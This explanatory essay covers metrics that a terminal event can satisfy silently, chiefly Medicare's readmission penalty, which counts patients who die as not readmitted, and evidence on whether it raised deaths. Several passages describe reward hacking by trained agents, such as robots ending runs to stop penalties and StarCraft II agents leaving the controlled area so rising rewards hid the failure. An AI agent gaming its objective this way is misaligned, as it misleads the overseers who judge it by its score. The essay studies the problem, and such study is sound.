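# Specifying objectives when a terminal event can silently satisfy the target

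## How a terminal event can satisfy a target

Many objectives count the absence of a bad event as success. Insurers judge hospitals by how few discharged patients come back, software firms judge support systems by how few customers ask for more help, and engineers train simulated robots with a small penalty for the energy they use. If the patient dies, the customer gives up or the robot's run ends, the bad event can no longer happen or is no longer recorded, so the score can improve although nobody is better off. Biostatisticians study this problem as competing risks. In AI it is one variety of reward hacking, in which an agent earns its score in a way its designers did not intend.

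In a hypothetical example, hospital A discharges 1,000 patients. Within 30 days, 200 return as inpatients, 80 die without returning, and 720 do neither. Hospital B is the same, except that 40 more patients die without returning. Had they lived, 20 of them would have returned and 20 would not, so hospital B has 180 readmissions, 120 deaths without readmission, and 700 patients who do neither.

Any patient would prefer A, but B has the lower readmission rate, 18% against 20%. B's rate is still lower when the calculation leaves out patients who died and so could not be readmitted. A does better when death and readmission count together as one bad outcome.

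| Treatment of patients who die first | Hospital A | Hospital B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay in, as patients who did not return | 200 of 1,000 = 20.0% | 180 of 1,000 = 18.0% | B |
| They drop out of the calculation | 200 of 920 = 21.7% | 180 of 880 = 20.5% | B |
| Death or readmission counts as one outcome | 280 of 1,000 = 28.0% | 300 of 1,000 = 30.0% | A |

B wins the top two rows for different reasons. With the dead still in the denominator, B gains as soon as a single one of the 40 would have come back. Dropping the dead helps B only because the people who died were sicker than the rest: half of them were due to return, against roughly a fifth of everyone else. Had just 4 of the 40 been due to return, B would have scored 196 of 880, or 22.3%, and looked worse than A. So dropping the dead is neutral only if death takes likely and unlikely returners in equal proportion,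 which is a strange thing to expect of death. (The combined outcome has a blind spot of its own. Had all 40 been due to return, both hospitals would score 28%.)

Real hospital records show the same effect. *Hospital readmission rates* (Laudicella, Li Donni and Smith, 2013) studied emergency hip fracture admissions in England for 290,000 patients aged 65 and over. A hospital that keeps more frail patients alive has more frail patients who can be readmitted, and adjusting for recorded illness does not remove the difference because the records miss some of that frailty. The study found evidence that this selection biases the usual statistical models against hospitals with low mortality. In *Electrolyte abnormalities and clinical outcomes in heart failure patients*, patients with the abnormalities had a 41% higher adjusted rate of death within 30 days than other patients, and were readmitted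 less often. Their deaths rose steeply in the first ten days after discharge. The study attributes a substantial part of the lower readmission rate, though probably not all of it, to those deaths.

### The terms

The *target event* is the event an objective counts and is meant to reduce or bring about, here a readmission. A *terminal event* is one after which the target event can no longer happen or be seen. A terminal event *silently satisfies* a target when it makes the score record success and nothing in the score shows why. Hospital B's 18% is an example, since a reader can't learn about the 40 extra deaths from that number.

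Statisticians call a terminal event that prevents the target event a *competing event*. For example, a man who dies of cardiovascular disease cannot die of prostate cancer (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018, *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*). Whether an event competes depends on the target. Death from another cause competes with cardiovascular disease when the disease alone is the outcome (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026, *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*), but not when the outcome is "disease or death, whichever comes first".

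*Censoring* means that observation stops while the target event could still happen later. A patient who moves abroad on day 10 may enter a foreign hospital on day 20 without anyone recording it, so that patient's outcome is missing. The outcome of a patient who died on day 10 is known, because that patient can never be readmitted. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* treats this distinction as a key concept in the field. It also warns that standard methods often assume that the time of censoring carries no information about the person's future.

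An outcome is *truncated by death* when it is undefined, rather than missing, because the person has died. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (2023) discusses a trial of the drug Epo with IQ as its outcome, in which a considerable share of participants had died and so had no IQ to measure. It quotes the international guideline for drug trials, under which values after such an event "do not exist". Any number an analyst enters for these participants is therefore a judgment about how to value death. Analysts of quality of life often enter zero, treating death as the worst possible state, but *Causal Inference for All* (2026) notes that it is not always clear whether death should rank below survival in a very bad condition.

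A *hazard* is the rate at which an event occurs among those who can still have it. In *Competing risk of mortality in association studies of non-fatal events*, the hazard of a hip fracture at a given moment applies only to people who are alive and have not yet broken a hip. If 900 of hospital A's patients are alive and have not returned by the morning of day 15, and 9 return that day, the hazard for the day is 1%. An *absorbing state* is a state in a model that cannot be left once entered. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes an illness-death model, in which a person can pass from health to illness and from either one to death, the absorbing state.

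The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. Each gain or loss is a *reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest return. The end of a run is an absorbing state, and someone has to decide its value.

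### Whose ending it is

In the hospital example the person served dies. That is the most serious case, but a target can also be satisfied when the person leaves. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if the customer exits after Fin's last answer without asking for more. The second group can include both customers whose problems were solved and customers who gave up in disgust. Intercom calls this group "assumed resolution", so anyone comparing the two counts can see how much of the total is assumed rather than confirmed, which a single combined figure would hide.

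In other cases, the terminal event ends the agent's own run. Designers of simulated walking robots commonly stop a run when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that without this rule, a robot that walks well for ten seconds, falls and then thrashes about would keep collecting penalties for wasted energy, which would outweigh the reward for its good steps. But the rule also means that falling ends the penalties. Whether the robot gets a higher total reward by falling depends on the reward it could have collected by staying up.

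Recording can also stop while the person and the process carry on. Drug trials count side effects but may stop recording them when a patient quits treatment early. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* therefore treats any event that prevents a side effect or its recording as a competing event, including dropping out for reasons linked to the disease or the therapy. Longer follow-up can find a side effect that happened after the patient quit, or a customer whose problem came back, but it can't find a readmission that death has prevented.

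### How the score improves

In the simplest case, a terminal event prevents the target event, and the score counts the target event as absent. Young and colleagues note that "died of prostate cancer" is zero both for people who are still alive and for people who died of something else first. They imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through cardiovascular disease. Nobody who takes it dies of prostate cancer, so if even one patient on placebo does, the drug appears protective. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025) puts "protected" in quotation marks for patients who avoid one cause of death by dying of another first.

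A milder version may have occurred in a real trial that Young and colleagues reanalyzed. It assigned 125 prostate cancer patients to high-dose estrogen and 127 to placebo. In the estrogen group 26 died of prostate cancer, against 35 on placebo, which looks like a benefit. But 63 in the estrogen group died of other causes, against 54 on placebo, so each group had 89 deaths in total. The confidence intervals are wide enough for chance to explain either difference, so the trial does not establish that estrogen killed anyone. Still, a report of only the prostate cancer deaths would have omitted what matters most to a patient, that just as many people died on estrogen as on placebo.

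A score can also improve because the case drops out, as in the middle row of the table. Clinical researchers drop cases whenever they analyze only the participants with complete measurements. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* warns that this avoids bias only if the missing measurements are unrelated to the treatment or to any characteristic of the patients. Otherwise the result usually doesn't correspond to a clear clinical question.

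Finally, a terminal event can satisfy a target by ending a running cost. A clear human example is *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), which the consulting firm Arthur D. Little wrote for the tobacco company Philip Morris. Its list of the state's gains from smoking in 1999 includes 1,193 million crowns saved because smokers had died early: 968 million in health care, 196 million in pensions and 28 million in housing for the elderly. When the public learned of this, Philip Morris apologized for "terrible judgment", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Philip Morris Apologizes for Smokers Report*.

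The entry is a pure example of a terminal event counted as a saving, but the report's conclusion did not depend on it. The overall balance was a surplus of 5,815 million crowns. Nearly all the income behind it came from tobacco taxes, and Arthur D. Little wrote that the result would hold without the indirect savings. The report also lists 1,367 million crowns of income tax lost through early deaths, so by its own figures the deaths cost the treasury slightly more than they saved.

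*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, includes a task in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state, which ends the run. The agent should end the run early in the version where every step loses a point, but not in the version where every step earns one. Many programs for imitation learning, which trains agents to copy demonstrations, wrongly give the ended run a value of zero. If the rewards such a program has learned are all negative, zero is the highest value available, so the agent ends the run early in both versions. The program then gets an undeservedly good result in the version where ending early is correct.

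### A flawed measure and a harm

A measure's definition is enough to show that it scores a terminal event as success. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a check of this sort, which compares the score of a run that contains the unwanted behavior with the score of the same run changed as little as possible to remove it. If the worse run scores higher, the objective probably has a loophole. Hospitals A and B are such a pair. Showing that the flaw has hurt anyone requires separate evidence that people or systems acted differently because of the measure and that the change did damage.

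In *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, Glance, Li and Dick (2017) examine what they call the "death bonus" in the measure the US Medicare program uses to fine hospitals for excess readmissions. Using 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals in New York State, they graded each hospital on readmissions within seven days, and then on readmission or death in hospital combined. Of the 164 hospitals that were average on readmissions alone, 23 moved up a grade on the combined measure and 11 moved down.

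Not all of that movement is a death bonus. The combined outcome varied about four times as much between hospitals, which by itself makes more of them stand out from the average. Glance and colleagues also assumed, but did not test, that the combined outcome reflects quality better. Their result shows that how deaths are counted can change a hospital's grade, but it does not show whether any patient died because of the fines.

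Watching an agent's behavior is also not enough to tell whether ending the run is the best policy under its reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, has an agent cross a small world with pits in it, where falling into a pit ends the run. When the pit's reward is 20 points, ending the run there is the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten training runs. When the reward was 5 points, the agent also went for the pit, but only because training had failed to find a better policy. The two agents behaved the same way, and *Q-Learning Lab* initially mistook the 5-point case for reward hacking.

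Both the flaw and the harm can arise without bad intent. A hospital manager can try a new discharge routine, see readmissions fall from 20% to 18% and keep the routine in good faith. The manager would see the same figure if the routine had caused 40 deaths at home. Talk of motive is even more misleading with trained agents. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* objects to the phrase "reward hacking" because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimizing a faulty function. Dharna and colleagues write that agents that piled up points in a game and neglected its real goal "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

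They also recount an experiment in which researchers trained a team of agents to win small skirmishes in the battle game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them, and the game's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over the fighting. Rewards went up, and the researchers believed training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing.

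## How Medicare's readmission penalty counts patients who die

Hospital B beat hospital A because the calculation counted its dead patients as not readmitted. Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, does much the same when it fines hospitals for readmissions. Its statisticians adjust for how sick each hospital's patients were on arrival, but someone who dies at home in the month after discharge still counts as not readmitted.

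### From a readmission to a fine

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the government to create the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which began fining hospitals on October 1, 2012. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calculates the fines. Its guide for hospitals, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, lists the six conditions and procedures covered: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement.

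The calculation starts with whether each patient had an unplanned readmission to any acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge. The cause doesn't matter. In CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2024), the minutes of a meeting about a new readmission measure, a developer notes that a return after a car accident counts too. A patient who is readmitted three times in the 30 days counts once.

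A statistical model then produces two numbers for each condition at each hospital. The *expected* number is how many of the hospital's patients would return if an average hospital had treated them, given their ages and illnesses. The *predicted* number is how many would return given this hospital's own record. The *excess readmission ratio* is the predicted number divided by the expected number. CMS multiplies this ratio by the national readmission rate to get the rate it publishes. With 200 predicted readmissions, 190 expected and a national rate of 18%, the ratio is 1.05 and the published rate is 18.9%.

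The fine depends on the ratio. CMS originally compared each ratio with 1. Since fiscal 2019 it has used the median ratio among hospitals with a similar share of patients who are also on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The formula is:

*Fine, as a share of payments = the sum over all conditions of (ratio − peer median, or zero if that is negative) × (the condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments) × a scaling factor*

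The scaling factor keeps the switch to peer medians from changing Medicare's total savings. The fine can't exceed 3%. It reduces a hospital's base payment for every patient in traditional Medicare, not only for patients with the six conditions (Quality Reporting Center, 2023).

Suppose hospitals A and B each receive $100 million a year from Medicare, including $10 million for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example. Suppose also that each has 190 expected readmissions under the model, that the peer median and the scaling factor are both 1, and that the predicted numbers match the actual ones. Hospital A has 200 readmissions, 5.3% more than expected, so its fine is 5.3% of the $10 million, or about $530,000. Hospital B has 180, fewer than expected, so it pays nothing for this condition.

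Each excess readmission costs hospital A about $53,000, more than five times the $10,000 Medicare pays for an average stay. Each one raises the ratio by 1/190, and the formula applies that increase to the payments for all 1,000 patients. A death that prevents an excess readmission saves the hospital the same amount. Real savings would be smaller because the model moves each hospital's predicted number toward the average, most strongly at hospitals with few patients.

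Only excesses enter the sum, so a hospital can't offset a bad result on heart failure with a good one on pneumonia, and a hospital already below the median on every measure gains no money from a further fall. But few hospitals are in that position. Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) reports an estimate that 2,832 hospitals, or 83% of those eligible, will be fined in fiscal 2027, and that the fines will take 0.48% of their Medicare payments.

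### Which deaths count, and how

Published papers disagree about whether the calculation includes patients who die after discharge. The rules are easy to misread. The clearest recent version is in CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2025), which describes a measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Yale's Center for Outcomes Research and Evaluation (CORE) modeled the sepsis measure on the existing ones and developed it for CMS. It covers patients who are at least 65, leave the hospital alive, and do not transfer to another acute care hospital. CORE excludes patients who leave against medical advice, go to hospice, or lack at least 30 days of Medicare enrollment after discharge.

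In September 2024, Zhenqiu Lin, who directs CORE's healthcare analytics, told a member of the expert panel that CORE does not exclude people who die outside the hospital within 30 days. Lin explained that some of these patients could still have readmissions, and that CORE generally avoids using later events to decide who belongs in the group. Read literally, the enrollment rule would instead drop anyone who dies on day 10, since that person has only ten days of enrollment. Hospitals would then be in the middle row of the earlier table, where deaths improve the score only if the patients who die are mostly those likely to be readmitted.

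Lin's reasons are good, because a patient can return on day 5 and die on day 12, and dropping everyone who died would erase that readmission. Lin's answer fits the enrollment rule only if death doesn't count as a lapse in enrollment, so the rule must be meant for people who leave Medicare coverage alive. Lin was speaking about sepsis, but CMS says the method is similar to that of its other 30-day measures, so the same treatment very likely applies to all six current conditions. Medicare's measure therefore works like the top row of the table.

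Deaths before discharge affect the score differently, because those patients never enter the calculation. A hospital that discharges 1,000 patients alive and readmits 180 has a rate of 18%. Suppose it then improves its intensive care and saves 50 very frail patients who would have died before discharge. If 20 of them return within the month, the hospital has 200 readmissions among 1,050 patients, and its rate rises to 19%. Lisa Suter of CORE raised this problem in December 2024, when a panel member suggested checking the sepsis measure against a measure of how well hospitals treat sepsis. Suter said that patients with poorly managed sepsis may die, so those who reach discharge are a selected group of survivors. Laudicella and colleagues found evidence of the same bias in English hip fracture patients.

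Excluding patients discharged to hospice removes many of those expected to die, which probably reduces the distortion. But the exclusion depends on where the patient goes at discharge, so the measure still includes someone who goes home and dies there a week later. Quality Reporting Center (2024) told hospitals that an unplanned readmission within the 30 days counts even if the patient spent time in a hospice facility between the two stays.

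### What risk adjustment can and cannot fix

The expected number of readmissions limits the advantage a hospital can get from deaths. CORE fits its model to the outcomes of patients across the country, including those who died at home and so never returned. If a tenth of patients with a certain mix of illnesses die within a month of discharge nationwide, the expected number already reflects those deaths. A hospital therefore gets no automatic advantage from treating very old and very sick people. It benefits when its patients die more often than similar patients elsewhere.

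CORE adjusts for illnesses patients had before or on arrival, and deliberately leaves out what the hospital did. For sepsis, the model has about 160 risk variables, from organ failure to the type of bacteria, but not length of stay or where patients went after discharge. That is the right choice for a measure of quality, since adjusting for poor care would excuse it. But it also means the model can't correct for deaths that poor care causes. If a hospital sends people home too early and some die there, its expected readmissions stay the same while its actual readmissions fall.

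The model also doesn't predict readmission very well. Its C-statistic is 0.65, which means that in a pair of patients where only one came back, it assigns that patient the higher risk 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suter told the panel that mortality models reach 0.80 to 0.90, because illness explains much of who dies but only a small part of who returns. Access to care and its coordination matter more for readmission. So two hospitals with the same expected number of readmissions can still have quite different patients.

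### The price of a readmission and the price of a death

A separate CMS program, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, also pays hospitals for keeping patients alive. It withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments and returns the money according to performance, as CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) describes. Deaths are only one part of the performance score.

Abdul-Aziz, Hayward and colleagues (2017) compared Medicare's penalties for readmissions and deaths in *Association Between Medicare Hospital Readmission Penalties and 30-Day Combined Excess Readmission and Mortality*. A hospital could lose up to 3% of its payments over readmissions but only about 0.2% over deaths. In their data, 17% of hospitals paid readmission penalties despite lower-than-expected mortality, and the rules favored another 16% despite higher-than-expected mortality.

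Those percentages don't show that deaths produced the good readmission scores, since a hospital can do well on one outcome and badly on the other for unrelated reasons. Whether deaths rose after the fines began is a separate and disputed question. The payment gap matters because a mortality incentive of equal size could have offset the flaw in the readmission measure. A hospital whose readmissions fell while its deaths rose would then have lost on one program what it gained on the other. Because the mortality incentive is 0.2%, compared with 3% for readmissions, the loss is unlikely to cancel the gain.

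### Returns that leave no mark on the score

Patients can also return to a hospital without counting as readmitted. A doctor can treat them in the emergency department and send them home, or keep them for observation, which the hospital bills as outpatient care even if they spend a night or two in a hospital bed. Neither counts, because neither is an inpatient admission. In a request for comment titled *Advancing Patient Safety and Outcomes Across the Hospital Quality Programs*, CMS acknowledged that readmission rates for the covered conditions had fallen since the program began, while studies found that emergency visits and observation care after discharge had increased over the same period.

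That pattern could mean hospitals relabeled some readmissions to avoid fines. It could also mean doctors learned to treat more problems without admitting people, which would be good for patients and cheaper for Medicare. The readmission rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But unlike death, an observation stay doesn't prevent a later readmission, and CMS can find the bill for it. CMS already publishes a measure of excess days in acute care that uses such records, but doesn't use it to set the fines.

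The largest group outside the count was people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover its members. For the program's first 14 years, readmitting these patients didn't affect a hospital's score. Leaving them out of both the numerator and the denominator didn't automatically improve any hospital's score, but it meant the score was based on a shrinking share of patients. More than half of all people on Medicare are now in these plans, according to CMS.

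Starting in fiscal 2027, CMS also includes Medicare Advantage patients in the readmission measures and uses two years of data instead of three. The mortality measures that affect payment won't include these patients until fiscal 2032. For those five years, a hospital can lose money under one program when a Medicare Advantage patient is readmitted, but that patient's death won't count in the other program's mortality measures. The change fixes a gap in the readmission count but temporarily makes the imbalance between the two incentives a little worse.

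### The sepsis measure

On July 31, 2026, CMS adopted the sepsis measure as the program's seventh. Hospitals will receive confidential reports of their results during fiscal 2028 and 2029, and the measure will affect payments from fiscal 2030. CMS had proposed to start a year earlier, as ICD10monitor's *Sepsis A Proposed Addition to the Hospital Readmission Program* reported. The agency expects the new fines to save between $0 and $170 million.

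Counting patients who die as not readmitted is a particular problem for sepsis. CORE found that patients with severe sepsis had higher mortality and readmission rates than patients with milder forms. The patients most likely to return are therefore also among the most likely to die first, so their deaths prevent more readmissions than the same number of deaths spread evenly across patients would.

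When the panel member asked about deaths in September 2024, Lin acknowledged that they could pose a competing-risk problem and said CORE was studying it. By the December meeting, CORE had concluded that mortality was "unlikely to have substantive effect on the measure results". CORE sent panel members the details beforehand, but the published minutes omit the method and any figures.

The conclusion is plausible for most hospitals. Among those with at least 25 sepsis admissions, the middle half had published rates between 17.3% and 18.9%, a gap of 16 readmissions per 1,000 patients. If half of the patients who died would otherwise have returned, closing that gap through deaths would take 32 extra deaths per 1,000. The real number would be higher because the model pulls scores toward the average. Few hospitals are likely to have mortality more than three percentage points worse than their peers'.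 But the fine has no such threshold, so every readmission prevented at a hospital above its peer median lowers the fine.

The method also affects how reassuring the finding is. One common competing-risks method estimates the share of all discharged patients, including those who die, who return within 30 days. When CMS can follow everyone for the full 30 days or until death, that share equals the ordinary yes-or-no readmission rate. This kind of analysis would therefore find that accounting for deaths has almost no effect, however many patients died. Counting death and readmission as one outcome can give a different answer, as it did for some of the New York hospitals that Glance and colleagues graded.

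CORE tested its model on patients from 2022 and 2023, when no hospital faced a fine under this measure. A finding that deaths barely affected scores in those years doesn't show how hospitals will discharge sepsis patients once fines depend on the measure. CMS could use the two years of confidential reports to find out, by comparing changes in each hospital's readmissions with changes in its deaths after discharge.

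In *SHM Submits Comments on Medicare Program* (2026), the Society of Hospital Medicine objected to the sepsis measure for a different reason, arguing that 30 days is too long to hold a hospital responsible for readmissions. It cited a study of ten academic medical centers in which reviewers judged more than 36% of readmissions in the first week preventable, against 23% of later ones, and asked for a seven-day window. The letter doesn't mention deaths after discharge. A shorter window would leave less time for a death to prevent a readmission, but it would not remove the problem, since patients also die in the first week.

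## What happened to readmissions and deaths after the penalty

Readmissions fell after Congress created the penalty in March 2010. Over the same years, deaths in the month after discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia. Some cardiologists argued that the penalty was causing deaths. Other researchers, mostly using the same Medicare records, found no sign that it was.

### How far readmissions fell

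Between 2010 and 2016, the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 19.0% to 15.9% for heart attacks and from 23.6% to 21.4% for heart failure, according to the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission's (MedPAC's) *Mandated report* (2018). Pneumonia readmissions fell by 1.7 percentage points. For conditions outside the program, the rate fell less, from 16.3% to 15.6%. MedPAC advises Congress, and in 2008 it had recommended penalizing readmissions.

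The timing suggests that the law contributed to the fall in readmissions. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) reports monthly rates from 2006 to 2014, adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses. Heart failure readmissions were flat until the law passed. They then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month until the fines began in October 2012, and by 0.022 points a month afterwards. Hospitals had reason to act early, because CMS based the first fines on patients discharged between July 2008 and June 2011.

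Part of the fall in adjusted rates came from better record-keeping. In 2011 the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim rose from 9 to 24, according to a later MedPAC update. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 200 readmissions, the number a fixed risk model predicts. If its staff start listing more of the same patients' illnesses, the model may predict 210. The adjusted rate then drops from 20% to about 19%, even though the same 200 people came back.

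MedPAC found that heart failure readmissions fell by 2.2 points before adjustment and 3.3 points after it. The agency thinks some of the extra recorded illness was real, so the right figure is probably in between. Its update cites a 2019 paper in which Ody and colleagues make the stronger claim that researchers had overstated the program's success.

Patients also kept coming back to the hospital about as often as before. For the five conditions the program covered by 2016, adjusted readmissions fell by 2.8 points, while observation stays rose by 1.0 point and emergency visits by 2.0. Total returns rose by about 0.3 points. MedPAC doubts that hospitals were relabeling readmissions to avoid fines, because emergency visits and observation stays grew just as fast among people who had not recently been in the hospital. Still, the main change seems to be that hospitals readmitted fewer of the patients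 who returned and treated more of them in the emergency department or under observation.

### The evidence for extra deaths

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) divided 8.3 million hospital stays into four 30-month periods. The first two, from April 2005 to March 2010, came before the law. The third ran from the law's passage to the first fines, and the fourth began with those fines. The study weighted the patients to make the periods comparable and measured how deaths within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next.

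| Change in deaths within 30 days of discharge, in percentage points | Between the two periods before the law | After the law passed | After the fines began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant difference from the earlier trend |

Heart failure deaths were already rising before the law, but they rose faster afterwards, by an extra 0.22 points after the law passed and another 0.25 points after the fines began. Pneumonia deaths exceeded their earlier trend by 0.22 points and then another 0.40 points. Together, these increases left heart failure deaths 0.47 points above the level that the old trend would have reached by the last period, and pneumonia deaths 0.62 points above it.

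With about 3 million stays for each condition over the decade, that comes to roughly 10,000 deaths in five years, before subtracting the improvement for heart attacks. This number estimates the deaths caused by the program only if nothing else changed the trend.

The rise was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, whose deaths silently satisfy the target. This is consistent with the penalty doing harm. But Wadhera and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths within 45 days of *admission* for any of the three conditions, so they did not conclude that the policy had caused the deaths.

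The other main study on this side, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018), used an American Heart Association clinical registry to follow 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. It found that 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% in the years before the law to 18.4% in the years of fines, while 30-day deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6% and deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

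The rise in one-year mortality is more alarming than the 30-day rise, but the penalty explains it less well. Of the 5-point rise, 3.6 points came after day 30, when a death no longer improves the hospital's score. Worse care in the first month could still shorten lives later, but the same pattern would also appear if patients were sicker overall.

### Deaths that moved out of the hospital

A patient with end-stage heart failure who would once have died in the hospital on the eighth day might now go home with hospice care on the sixth day and still die on the eighth. A study that counts deaths from discharge would record an additional death, while one that counts from admission would record no change.

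Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. Khera and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2014, the share of heart failure patients who died in the hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while the share who died in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. The combined death rate, measured in a slightly different group of patients, rose half as much, from 12.7% to 13.6%. For pneumonia, the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. These are raw rates. After adjustment for illness, the combined rate fell for both conditions.

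This is a good explanation for most of the pneumonia result and perhaps half of the heart failure result, but a flat combined rate doesn't prove that deaths only moved from the hospital stay to the period after it. The rate would also stay flat if hospitals had become better at keeping patients alive during the stay and worse at looking after them afterwards, and in that case the harm would be real.

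Hospice care similarly complicates the registry study, because hospice use among its patients doubled between 2010 and 2014. MedPAC notes that after Gupta, Allen and colleagues removed hospice patients, the rise in 30-day deaths was no longer statistically significant, though a smaller rise in one-year deaths remained. But removing these patients excludes more deaths from the later years than from the earlier ones, so the rise would shrink regardless of its cause.

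### When the rise began

Khera and colleagues tested whether the monthly trends in readmissions and deaths changed when the law passed in 2010 or when the fines began. The readmission trend clearly changed in 2010, but they found no significant change in the trend for deaths after discharge at either date. In a more flexible analysis, heart failure deaths began rising in 2007, three years before the law, and they concluded that the program had not raised mortality. Zhenqiu Lin, who co-wrote the study, is from CORE, which develops the readmission measures, though that affiliation doesn't make the numbers wrong.

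The study that found no significant bend in heart failure deaths is statistically compatible with the harm that Wadhera and colleagues reported. Its best estimate was that the rise in deaths steepened by 0.006 points a month when the law passed, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. A steepening of 0.015 points a month, the top of that interval, would have left deaths about 0.23 points above trend on average over the next 30 months. Wadhera and colleagues estimated 0.22.

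For pneumonia, the two studies do conflict. The upper end of Khera and colleagues' interval is an average excess of about 0.03 points after the law passed, whereas Wadhera and colleagues estimated 0.22. Much of the disagreement is about the trend before 2010. Khera and colleagues estimated that pneumonia deaths were already rising by 0.005 points a month, or 0.15 points every 30 months, whereas Wadhera and colleagues found a rise of only 0.04. The later increase looks like a continuation when compared with the steeper of these trends.

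An early start can also distort a comparison of averages. Suppose that heart failure deaths were flat until the end of 2006, then rose by 0.007 points every month, the rate Khera and colleagues estimated, and that nothing changed in 2010. Across the four 30-month periods, the average would rise by 0.16, 0.21 and then 0.21 points. That looks like an acceleration of 0.05 points after the law, even though the trend had been a straight line for three years. This effect accounts for less than a quarter of the reported excess, so an early start alone does not explain the heart failure result.

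Critics of the program (HRRP) sometimes made much larger claims. In 2017, the cardiologists Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy published a table with the American College of Cardiology that compared the actual heart failure death rate with a hypothetical rate "without HRRP". The actual rate rises from 7.9% in 2008 to 9.2% in 2014, while the hypothetical rate falls from 7.9% to 6.6%. The two already differ in 2009, the year before the law passed. Medicare began publishing hospitals' readmission rates that year, so some early effect is conceivable. But the death rate was already rising, and that trend would have had to reverse sharply for the rate to fall to 6.6%.

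### Sicker patients

The mix of patients admitted to hospital also changed. Between 2010 and 2016, heart failure admissions per person on Medicare fell by 14%, and MedPAC thinks the drop was mostly in milder cases, which doctors had started to treat without admission. One reason was a separate audit program that began in 2010, the same year as the readmission law. Medicare's contractors challenged short hospital stays as unnecessary and refused to pay for some of them.

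Admitting fewer mild cases can by itself raise the death rate. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 heart failure patients die in the month after discharge, a rate of 8.0%. If doctors stop admitting the 140 mildest cases, 4 of whom would die whether or not they were admitted, the remaining 860 patients have 76 deaths. The rate rises to 8.8%, although no additional patients have died. The same change would tend to raise the readmission rate, since milder cases are less likely to return, which makes the actual fall in readmissions more impressive.

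The readmission penalty probably did not drive the fall in admissions, because admissions fell even more for conditions outside the program. Some evidence that admitted patients were sicker also doesn't depend on how hospitals fill in claims. The later MedPAC update reports that the share of heart failure patients who went home without home health care fell from 49.1% in 2010 to 45.1% in 2017, while more went to hospice or nursing facilities.

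After MedPAC adjusted for illness, deaths during the stay or within 30 days of discharge fell for all three of the original conditions. Before adjustment, heart failure deaths had risen, so the direction of that result depends on how sick one believes the later patients were. Better coding of diagnoses makes both adjusted readmissions and adjusted deaths look lower, so if it exaggerated the fall in readmissions, it also exaggerated the fall in deaths.

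The registry offers a partial check because it records clinical details that insurance claims lack. One-year mortality rose from 34.5% to 38.1%, an increase of 3.6 percentage points, before adjustment for patients' clinical details, and by 5.0 points after it. By the registry's measures, the later patients were no sicker than the earlier ones and may have been healthier. I would count this as the best evidence against the view that sicker patients explain the whole increase, except that the registry's 416 hospitals volunteered to take part and may not resemble the rest.

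### Comparing hospitals with one another

If avoided readmissions were killing patients, deaths should have risen most at the hospitals where readmissions fell most. *Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge* (Dharmarajan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined about 3,500 hospitals and found a very weak link in the opposite direction. For heart failure, the correlation between a hospital's change in readmissions and its change in deaths after discharge was 0.066, so hospitals that cut readmissions more than average also tended, very slightly, to cut deaths. MedPAC repeated the analysis with later data, this time including deaths during the stay, and also got 0.066.

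A correlation that small explains less than half of one percent of the variation between hospitals. It is more reassuring than it looks, because deaths prevent readmissions, which should push the correlation in the opposite direction. But both rates will rise at a hospital whose patients become sicker, and a well-run hospital may improve on both, so these effects could easily mask a modest harm. Chance variation in the rates at small hospitals also pulls any correlation toward zero.

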